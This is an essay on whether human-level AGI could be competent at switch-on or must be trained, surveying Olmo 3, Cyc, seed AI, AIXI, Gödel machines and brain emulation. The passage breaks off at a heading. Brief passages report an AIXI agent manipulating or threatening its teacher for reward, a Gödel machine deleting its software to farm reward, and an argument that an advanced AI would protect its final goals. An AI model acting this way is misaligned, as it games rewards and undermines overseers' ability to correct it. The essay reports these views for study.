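# Must human-level artificial general intelligence be trained, or could it exist at switch-on?

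## What it means for a machine to be intelligent at switch-on

Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, unlike narrow systems such as chess programs. The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001, and it became the title of a book edited by Ben Goertzel. Today's leading AI systems got their abilities through training, which is any process that changes a system's stored parameters or memory through data or experience. But some researchers have held that a machine of the right design would be generally intelligent without training at switch-on, the moment it first runs.

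Whether AGI must be trained matters for forecasting it. Training takes time, data and computation, so a forecaster can estimate how much of each a project would need and add the training time to the date when the design is ready. A machine that needed no training could appear the day its code was finished, and outsiders might see very little beforehand. Whether such a machine is possible depends on what it must contain when it starts, and "intelligence" can mean several different things.

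### Learning ability, competence and knowledge

Learning ability is the capacity to acquire new skills and knowledge. Competence is what a system can do without further learning. Knowledge of particular fields, such as tax law or the anatomy of the knee, is narrower than competence, because a capable person can lack it and still reason, plan and read well.

A newborn child has a great deal of learning ability but almost no general competence or specialist knowledge. Helplessness at birth is no sign of a poor learner. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik points out in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* that, across a wide range of species, a longer childhood goes with greater intelligence in the adult. An adult surgeon has all three, but her specialist knowledge covers one field. If she moved to a tax office, she could still read and plan, but her knowledge of surgery would be useless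 and she would need some years to learn the new work. A traditional chess program beats every human player, but it does not learn from one game to the next and contains no knowledge of anything except chess.

People confuse skill with general intelligence because the two usually occur together in humans. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) writes that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and the ability that learned chess could have learned many other skills. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of general intelligence in a person, but in a program it is evidence of the programmers' intelligence. Chollet adds that a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a given task by building in enough prior knowledge or supplying enough training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of how well the system would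 cope with something new.

Language models show the same separation. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities taken from human intelligence testing, each worth ten points. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, got 9 for general knowledge and 10 for mathematics, but 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. The paper compares this to amnesia, because the model has to relearn its context in every interaction. The zero applies only to retention and doesn't measure how well the model learns within a single conversation.

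### How developers make a neural network

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple processing nodes, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection between nodes has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node affects the next. Programmers specify the arrangement of the layers and the training procedure, but not the weights, which start as random numbers.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training for a language model. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then looks up which token really came next and computes an error, the loss:

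L = −log p

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. The procedure changes each weight w by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a network with random weights gives each token a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000, so its loss is about 11.5 in natural logarithms, the same as guessing uniformly at random. As the network trains on trillions of tokens, the loss falls and the weights come to encode grammar, facts and methods of solving problems, because all of these help to predict text.

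For a leading model, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts. In post-training, which follows, developers train the model further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises the rest, adjusting the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as running the model's code. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

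Developers normally release a trained model with its weights fixed. They update models later, often by further fine-tuning or by connecting them to databases of recent facts, but conversations with users don't change the weights. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or "in context". In-context learning means picking up a task from the model's input, with no change to the weights.

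One practical reason to keep a model's weights fixed is that benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification, more than the cost of computation, holds back continual learning, meaning lasting learning after deployment. Some changes in the world also require only better text and software around the model, not new weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods of keeping a model competent as facts and tasks change, and which method worked depended on the kind of change. Online reinforcement learning handled updated facts best, although noisy rewards disrupted it, while compressing the model's context made it cheaper to run but did little to help it learn new tasks.

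### One language model, three switch-on moments

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. It is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. The larger of its two sizes has 32 billion weights. Its "switch-on" could mean any of three moments.

Switch-on could mean the first run, before training, when the weights are random. The model then has no competence or knowledge, and it responds to a question with a string of unrelated tokens. Whether it can learn depends on what counts as part of the machine. The network alone would produce noise however long it ran, but combined with its training code and about six trillion tokens of text, it forms a powerful learner. All the parts of that learner exist before training begins.

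The next candidate is the end of training, about 56 days later. The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages, one on selected data and one on long documents, brought the total to about 47 days, and post-training took about nine more. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, far less than a leading commercial model. The 56 days don't include the research that developed the training method.

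The finished model has competence and knowledge, but the two do not always improve together. Olmo 3.1 Think, a version that had further reinforcement learning after the 56 days, scores 96.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the earlier OLMo 2 scored 49.2%. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts that are often obscure, the newer model scores 30.9% and the older one 37.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam that mixes knowledge with reasoning, rose from 77.1% to 86.4%, so the newer model did not lose knowledge in general. The finished model can learn in context, within an input of about 65,000 tokens, but the training code, which did all the lasting learning, is not part of what a user runs.

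The last candidate is the start of a user's session, when a computer loads a copy of the finished weights. The model is competent and knowledgeable from the first word. To the user it looks intelligent at switch-on, and in a sense it is, but only because it has already been trained. The session adds the operator's instructions, perhaps some saved notes, and whatever the user types, but this text doesn't change the weights.

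Nobody doubts that a trained machine can be competent as soon as it is switched on. The disagreement is about whether a machine could be competent the first time it runs, before any training.

### Two definitions of AGI

Even for the first run, the answer depends on the definition of AGI. The term can mean a system that can already do nearly every job a person can do, or one that can learn to do them. In a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this distinction with Ilya Sutskever, of the company Safe Superintelligence, and Sutskever chose the second definition.

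The split is older than the term AGI. Chollet traces it to the early decades of the field, when Marvin Minsky defined AI by tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, while John McCarthy cared about tasks nobody had prepared the machine for. Chollet writes that, until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often left out learning. The definition in Goertzel's book combined the two views, requiring a system that could solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve ones unknown at its creation.

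Suppose a laboratory finishes a program that can learn any trade as quickly as an able person, and runs it for the first time, before training. Human-level AGI exists from that moment under the learning definition, but not yet under the competence definition, because the program cannot read, do arithmetic or name a single country. A machine with fixed weights might do every job that exists today but retain nothing new. It would meet the competence definition, at least until the jobs changed, but fail the learning one. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly favor the competence definition, since they ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. But lasting memory is one of their ten abilities, so a machine that stored nothing could score at most 90%, and they warn that it would be badly impaired whatever its total score.

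Because of this difference, two people can argue about AGI while meaning different things by it. In an email exchange published as *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Muehlhauser (2012) defined AGI as a capacity to achieve goals that matches or exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains. His correspondent, the AGI researcher Pei Wang, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang held that a system's intelligence comes mainly from its design, while what it can do also depends on its body, initial motivation and experience. He therefore accepted that there could be "baby AGIs", machines that are AGIs on their first run even if they can't yet do anything useful. Under Muehlhauser's definition, such a machine would not be an AGI until it reached human-level capacity.

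Both definitions have critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that no machine with finite resources could be strong at such a vast set of tasks, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance definitions also risk being so loose that existing systems pass, while Chollet's approach risks being too narrow, because a test of skill acquisition built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that learning definitions in general are hard to apply because broad enough pretraining can simulate learning. A system that seems to master a new task in minutes may have encountered a very similar one in its training data.

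The weak point of the learning definition, to my mind the more serious one, would be the missing limit on experience.

Given enough data, Olmo 3's training code and random weights can learn many things too, but 5.5 trillion tokens is several hundred times what a person could read in eighty years of doing nothing else. Definitions of intelligence based on learning therefore need some standard of efficiency. The definition in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* allows "a reasonable amount of experience", while Chollet defines intelligence entirely as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) takes a similar view and revives the psychologist H. Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity". By such a standard, a human-level learner would be remarkable on its first run, even with an empty memory.

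A forecaster needs two dates, one for when a human-level learner first runs and one for when a machine can do people's work. The gap between them depends on how much programmers can build into the machine and how much it must learn. Some people believe the right program could be broadly competent on its first run, before any training. Others argue that competence on a human scale comes only from education, experience or large amounts of data, as Alan Turing supposed in 1950 when he proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it. A third group wants programmers to supply an efficient ability to learn, and expects the machine to acquire the rest after it starts work.

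## The case for designing general intelligence in

Programmers can reread the knowledge they write into a machine. In a system of written rules, the fact that parents usually love their children takes up one line, which anyone can find, question or correct. In a trained network such as Olmo 3, billions of weights jointly encode that fact, and researchers can only work out indirectly how. Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that wherever errors have serious consequences, an AI should be able to give its reasons for every answer, down to the source of each fact it used. They also want everyone affected by such a system to be able to inspect its ethical principles.

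Designers also hope to choose the machine's goals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated benevolent AI as a design problem, since an AI's psychology would differ from ours in ways that depend partly on its designers' decisions. Pei Wang rejected this in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser. He argued that an adaptive system derives new goals from old ones using beliefs it gained from experience, so he expected the initial goals to gradually lose control of the system. In his view, good behavior would come mainly from education, as it does in children. Muehlhauser agreed that intermediate goals would change, but replied that an advanced AI would protect its final goals because keeping them would make it more likely to achieve them. He conceded that the most promising approach he knew of would have the AI learn human values.

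The last advantage is time. A child takes about twenty years to become a competent adult, and the next child has to start again, whereas a written rule works as soon as a programmer enters it and is in every copy of the program. But somebody has to write the rules, so this saves time only if writing them is faster than teaching, which the Cyc project tested for forty years.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started Cyc in 1984. His earlier programs, AM and EURISKO, had searched for new ideas by applying heuristics (rules of thumb). They made promising discoveries at first but then stalled, and Lenat concluded that a machine needed a broad base of common sense before it could keep learning. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), the plan was for people to enter millions of facts and rules by hand until the system's "knowledge pump" was primed. The system would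 then learn the rest for itself by reading ordinary text and running scientific experiments.

Cyc's staff had to write the common sense themselves because writers leave it out of books. Lenat (1995) gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. To find such facts, the staff looked for places where a writer had relied on the reader to know something. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the reader knows that "its" means the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then made each fact as general as they could. "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but they could not go much further, since different objects often share an owner or a country of origin.

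One general rule could save Cyc's staff from entering many specific ones by hand. Distinguishing each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing from all the others, such as a moose from a mouse, would have taken about a hundred million separate rules. The staff instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

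A rule in Cyc's logical language looks roughly like this:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

The symbol ∀ means "for any", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". So for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. Lenat and Marcus show how a program can use this rule to decide whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction. In outline:

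1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
2. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has walked for the first time.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

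The program then rejects the assumption, and the chain of steps is its explanation. Each rule is only true by default, because some parents don't love their children and some happy people don't smile. The result is therefore a strong argument rather than a proof, and it weakens as the chain grows. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 37% of the time.

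Reasoning was also slow, because Cyc's logic had to be rich enough to express anything people say to each other, and no known method reasons quickly in a logic that rich. The staff therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, such as one for chains of location (Austin is in Texas, which is in the United States), one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat reported that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. His team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. So the staff wrote much of Cyc's reasoning skill piece by piece, as they had written its knowledge.

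In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. By 1995, according to his progress article *CYC*, the project had taken 100 person-years and had about a million hand-written axioms. Liu puts the final figures at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 an assertion. The labor matched Lenat's higher estimate, but Cyc had about sixty times as many assertions as that estimate and was still not learning by itself from what it read. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, so more staff would not have helped much.

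Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged possible insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, because it had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. But to prepare Cyc for each customer, staff still interviewed experts, went through documents and entered what they found. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the software developer Stephen Wolfram called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself. Liu judges that Cyc failed, because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

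Of the designs in this section, Cyc has the best claim to competence at switch-on. Lenat and Marcus write that a copy on an ordinary laptop can almost instantly answer any of trillions of trillions of common-sense questions, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. Cyc does this without pretraining. But its competence is far narrower than a person's, and Lenat never expected hand-coding alone to make Cyc human-level.

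### Seed AI

A seed AI is an initial program that redesigns itself. In an early mailing-list post, Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term and described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall architecture. It uses each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build better hardware with nanotechnology.

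The fullest early account is by Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He thought that earlier AI projects had failed by looking for one simple principle of intelligence, such as logic or neural networks. Human intelligence, he argued, depends on many specialised parts that work together, and an AI would need something of about the same complexity. The process would go as follows:

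1. Programmers write a complete set of parts in primitive form. There are five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation, which strings thoughts together to reach a goal. The senses need not be human ones, and one of them might perceive program code directly. Together the parts make up a mind that works, though very badly.
2. The AI begins with small parts of itself. Programmers give it a clear measure of success for each one, which might be the speed of a single routine. A weak AI cannot understand large systems, but it does not get bored with small ones.
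3. Once the AI has improved a part, it is partly the cause of that part. If it later becomes more intelligent for any reason, it can return and improve the same part again.
4. As its ability grows, it can change deeper levels, from acquired expertise to underlying talents and finally to the basic subsystems that produce the talents.
5. When the AI has taken over enough of its own design, each improvement makes further improvements easier.

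Yudkowsky expected far more from an AI redesigning itself than from education, because education leaves the learner's brain as it is. He called human culture "weakly self-improving" because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the work have stayed roughly constant for tens of thousands of years. A seed AI could redesign its own memory, which a child at school can't do, and everything it learned afterwards would benefit. It might also gain hundreds of times more computing power if early results attracted funding.

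He also thought deliberate design could make changes that evolution could not. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many of the words are redundant. Evolution has never given the redundant words new meanings, because doing so would disrupt almost every protein in the body at once. A programmer could change the code and everything that depends on it at the same time.

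Yudkowsky did not claim that the first version would be competent. He wrote that programmers would probably do nearly all the useful work in the early stages, and that self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The paper's discussion of self-improvement assumes that somebody has already built some kind of general intelligence. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where such ideas are popular, likewise distinguishes a seed AI, which starts with minimal intelligence, from attempts to build a mind that is human-equivalent from the start.

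A seed AI therefore has some learning ability when it first runs and acquires most of its competence afterwards. The rewriting can count as training by the definition used here. If it works, the AI would develop faster than a child does.

The plan has a gap between the fourth step and the fifth, because a program might improve many of its parts and then run out of improvements it can find. J. S. Hall pointed out that even if people can build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can build another equal to itself, it does not follow that either can keep improving without limit. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this for the early stages, where he said nobody could count on exponential growth. He and the economist Robin Hanson went on to debate how fast the later stages would go.

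### AIXI

Marcus Hutter took the opposite view about simplicity. AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, fits on one line. As Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it, the agent lives in cycles. In each cycle it acts and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It chooses its action like this:

aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

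The symbols mean the following:

- k is the number of the current cycle, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k. The sign := means "is defined as".
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end.
- U is a universal computer, one that can run any program.
- q is a program that might describe the environment. Given the agent's actions, it outputs observations and rewards. The colon means "such that", so the last sum includes only programs that produce exactly the listed observations and rewards, past and future.
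- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more.
- Σ adds up over everything in the brackets after it, max takes the highest value that any action can give, and arg max returns the action that gives it. They alternate because the agent acts, observes and acts again.

Suppose AIXI controls two buttons, and only two programs could describe its world. The program lengths here are made up. Program A is 10 bits long and describes a world in which the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right always gives 0. Program B is 13 bits long and describes a world in which the left button gives 1 in odd-numbered cycles and the right gives 1 in even-numbered cycles. A has a weight of 1/1,024 and B has a weight of 1/8,192, so A starts with 8/9 of the total weight and B with 1/9.

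In the first cycle, both programs predict a reward of 1 for pressing left. AIXI presses left and receives 1, so the programs' weights stay the same. In the second cycle, left has an expected reward of 8/9 and right only 1/9, and either press would show which program is correct. AIXI presses left again and receives 0. Program A predicted 1, so it is ruled out and B gets all the weight. From then on, AIXI presses left in odd cycles and right in even ones.

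The formula was the same in every cycle, but the knowledge that the rewarded button alternates came from two presses. The real AIXI would never narrow the possibilities to one program, because infinitely many longer programs also fit the observations, including one in which the pattern ends at cycle 50. The longer programs have less weight, so they have little influence until the evidence favors them.

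No computer can run AIXI. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing the required output. Turing proved that no general method can identify these programs, so the agent could never determine whether it had the full sum. Hutter calls AIXI's actions "only limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce better and better guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but could never determine that they had settled.

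Hutter also proposed AIXI(t,l), a version that limits the length and running time of programs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives its computation time per action as proportional to t · 2^l, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time allowed for each program. With a limit of 100 bits, enough for about twelve characters of text, there could be 10³⁰ programs to run. A computer that ran a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. A much cruder approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, however, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

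Hutter does not claim that AIXI would be competent on its first run. He writes that it is "born" with essentially no knowledge of the world. An AIXI robot would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch, and without a teacher it "would simply run out of battery". The design also doesn't determine how AIXI would behave. Its fixed goal is reward, and Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher as a way to get more. He expected the answers to many questions about its conduct to depend on its upbringing. Wang does not consider AIXI intelligent at all, because it assumes unlimited resources.

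### The Gödel machine

AIXI can never change its own formula, even if that formula is wasteful. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements could refer to themselves.

Programmers supply an initial problem solver, which may be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever the programmers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. The programmers also supply a proof searcher, which runs alongside the problem solver and looks for a rewrite of the program together with a proof that making the rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. When the searcher finds both, the machine makes the rewrite,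 which may replace the proof searcher too.

"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search for better rewrites. A rewrite proven better than leaving the program as it is must therefore also be better than waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck with a change that looks good now but blocks a better one, at least relative to its axioms and utility function.

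The same rule protects the machine's goals. The machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one, so it could not switch to a function just because it offered large rewards. This is the clearest answer in any of these designs to Wang's worry that experience would change the goals. But the rule protects only the goal that the designers wrote, including any mistakes. Schmidhuber notes that if they wrote "maximise reward" and the environment offered unlimited reward for one repeated action, the machine might delete most of its own software and repeat that action forever.

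A Gödel machine cannot change its own code unless it can prove that the change is an improvement. Gödel's work implies that some true statements will always be unprovable from its axioms, and a real machine would also run out of time on many that were provable. Schmidhuber replies that humans face the same limits. But people often adopt a method because it has worked a few times, and the basic Gödel machine cannot do that unless it can prove that doing so raises expected utility. Cyc is also a discouraging precedent. Its theorem prover was a different program, but it also searched for proofs in a very expressive logic, and it timed out on many questions about everyday life. A Gödel machine would have the harder task of proving that one version of a complex program will do better than another for the rest of its lifetime, in a world about which it has only partial information.

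The new part of the design is the machine's ability to improve. On its first run, the machine is as competent as the problem solver its programmers put in. An untrained learning algorithm can do very little, and a skilled program got its skill from whoever wrote or trained it.

### The argument over hand-coding

The record of hand-coding is the strongest argument against this approach. Cyc had a consistent plan, a determined leader and four decades of work, but it did not reach the stage where learning was supposed to take over. Muggleton (2012), in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Turing had already considered programming a human-level machine by hand and thought it would take too much labor. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton later argued more generally that methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human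 knowledge.

Critics disagree about why hand-coding failed. Hutter argues that AI researchers chose deduction from known facts when they should have started with induction, which means inferring general rules from observations. Yudkowsky argues that a program with a symbol called "hamburger" has no knowledge of hamburgers and can only recognise the letters when they turn up again, so if he is right, another 30 million rules would not have helped.

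Lenat and Marcus reject the conclusion that explicit knowledge was a mistake. They think most researchers gave up because the work was hard, and looked for a "free lunch" in neural networks. They list failures of the language models of the time, including one that said Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet* but could not say whether he dies in the play. Examples like this show little about later models. Their other argument is less dated. Unlike a language model, Cyc provides a record of the facts and rules behind its answers.

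Other defenders put some of the blame on how Cyc was run. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research possibly because it was a closed, proprietary system. That may explain why other researchers didn't use it, but it doesn't explain why Cyc failed to start learning by reading even for Lenat's team, which had full access.

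These defenders now want to combine the two approaches. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, and says he himself has argued throughout his career for joining it to neural networks. In the version he and Lenat proposed, each half would check the other. A language model's claim would be suspect if no logical argument supported it, and a logical conclusion would be equally suspect if it almost never appeared in anything people had written. The language model could also improve Cyc's stilted English. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* likewise argues that giving language models ever more data and computation brings only marginal gains, and that trustworthy AI needs explicit common-sense reasoning.

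A combined system would keep the readable rules, and perhaps the written goals, but it would still need training. Lenat expected Cyc to learn to read once people had typed in enough common sense. In the combined system, the part that can read is a language model, which learns to do so through pretraining.

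## Minds copied after the learning is done

A copy of a trained language model is competent the first time it runs because it starts with the finished weights. If the original were human-level, the copy would be human-level at switch-on. Some researchers hope to do something similar with people by copying the brain of an educated adult.

### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation would be a software model of one particular brain, accurate enough to behave essentially as that brain did. The idea was familiar from science fiction when Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned it into a research plan after a workshop in Oxford. The plan has three stages:

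1. Scanning. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. Scanning of this kind destroys the brain.
2. Reconstruction. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. It then estimates what type of cell each neuron is and how strongly it affects its neighbours.
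3. Simulation. A computer repeatedly works out how every neuron responds to its inputs. The model also needs a body, simulated or robotic, to supply sensations and carry out movements.

Copying a brain would not require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the builders need a list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but don't need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is.

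An emulated adult would need no schooling if the scan captured what the adult had learned. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections. If they are right, a surgeon's training is physically recorded in her brain, where a scan could capture it, and her emulation could start work without going back to medical school.

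Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from a lesser success, a "species generic" emulation, which would have the full human capacity to learn but not necessarily any particular person's memories. It could learn as well as a human from its first run, but it might still need to be taught. Only an emulation of an individual, which keeps most of that person's memories and skills, would be sure to start out competent.

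Both kinds assume scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the small parts stop mattering individually. An engineer can imitate an old computer by reproducing its logic, without modelling the currents in its circuits. Emulation is feasible only if brains have such a level, and the finer that level is, the more computing an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP per second if modelled as a network of neurons that fire, and 10²² if the model must also follow electrical conditions inside each cell. If supercomputer trends continued, they expected $1 million to buy the first amount in 2019 and the second in 2033. At the slower pace of ordinary computers, the dates were 2042 and 2068. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if it needed no more detail than the electrical model.

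### From the fly to the human brain

Computing power now looks like the easier part of brain emulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data.

The most complete data come from the fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the entire central nervous system of one adult male, with 166,691 neurons. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image this one, and correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took an estimated 44 person-years. Even so, only 40.1% of the detected connections have a corrected neuron at both ends. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced the map's publication in September 2026, called it the largest brain map to date.

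Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) had already built a working model from an earlier map, of a female fly's brain, which they describe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They gave all 127,400 neurons the same simple behaviour. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts and rises or falls when connected neurons fire. If it reaches −45, the neuron fires. The size of each change depends on the number of synapses in the wiring diagram, multiplied by a single constant. The team had to tune only that constant, and they did not train the model. When they switched on the neurons that sense sugar, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100.

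Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91% were right. The figure falls to 84% if we exclude one large experiment where the right answer was easy to guess because most of the neurons did nothing. This is good evidence that copying an animal's wiring diagram can give a machine some of the animal's competence without the machine ever learning anything.

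The model's mistakes reflect the limits of a wiring diagram, which gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the strength or delay of each synapse, or the electrical properties of the cells. The model also ignores the shapes of neurons, direct electrical links between them, and neuropeptides, which are signalling chemicals that can act over long distances. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibitory neurons have no background activity to suppress, and the model failed to predict the effect of one such neuron on feeding. Its connection strengths also never change. With the same limitation, an emulated human surgeon might keep old skills but be unable to learn new ones, like the language models with no long-term memory.

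Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, propose filling some of these gaps by recording living brains, because a neuron's activity helps to reveal connection strengths that a photograph cannot show. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a roundworm's neurons. Physical limits make whole mammal brains far harder to record.

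Copying a fly is also weak evidence that anyone could copy a medical education, because it mostly copies what flies are born with. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) points out that fly brains are wired in much the same way from one individual to the next, and that this wiring accounts for most of what flies do, whereas learning matters far more in the mammalian cortex. He also discusses a wave of online demonstrations that followed the new map, including one in which a simulated fly seemed to play a video game. "We have not uploaded flies," he writes. The game-playing fly had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw, and some other projects relied so heavily on a trained program that the wiring hardly mattered.

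A better test would be to scan a mouse that had learned a maze and see whether its emulation could still run the maze. No one is close to this. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, roughly 0.2% of the whole. Researchers have imaged a similar volume of human cortex, 0.00007% of the brain, but had fully corrected their reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. The start-up Eon Systems nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon says it has already connected a fly brain to a virtual body, but its published code covered only the brain model, which came from Shiu's paper.

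The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was about $16,500 per neuron in the original roundworm project and is roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly hundred billion neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a baby fish's. An extrapolation in the report's at-a-glance summary puts the cost at about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the cost of a human map to around $100 billion.

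Experts disagree widely about whether and when brain emulation will work. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey gave a 40% chance that the structure of a well-preserved brain holds enough information for an emulation. When asked whether anyone could decode memories from such a brain, respondents clustered around 75% and 10%, so the median represents neither group well. The median dates for a successful emulation were 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Fewer than 8% of the people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the 2025 report's authors, makes a more optimistic forecast and predicts a human emulation within the next few decades.

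### Trained weights

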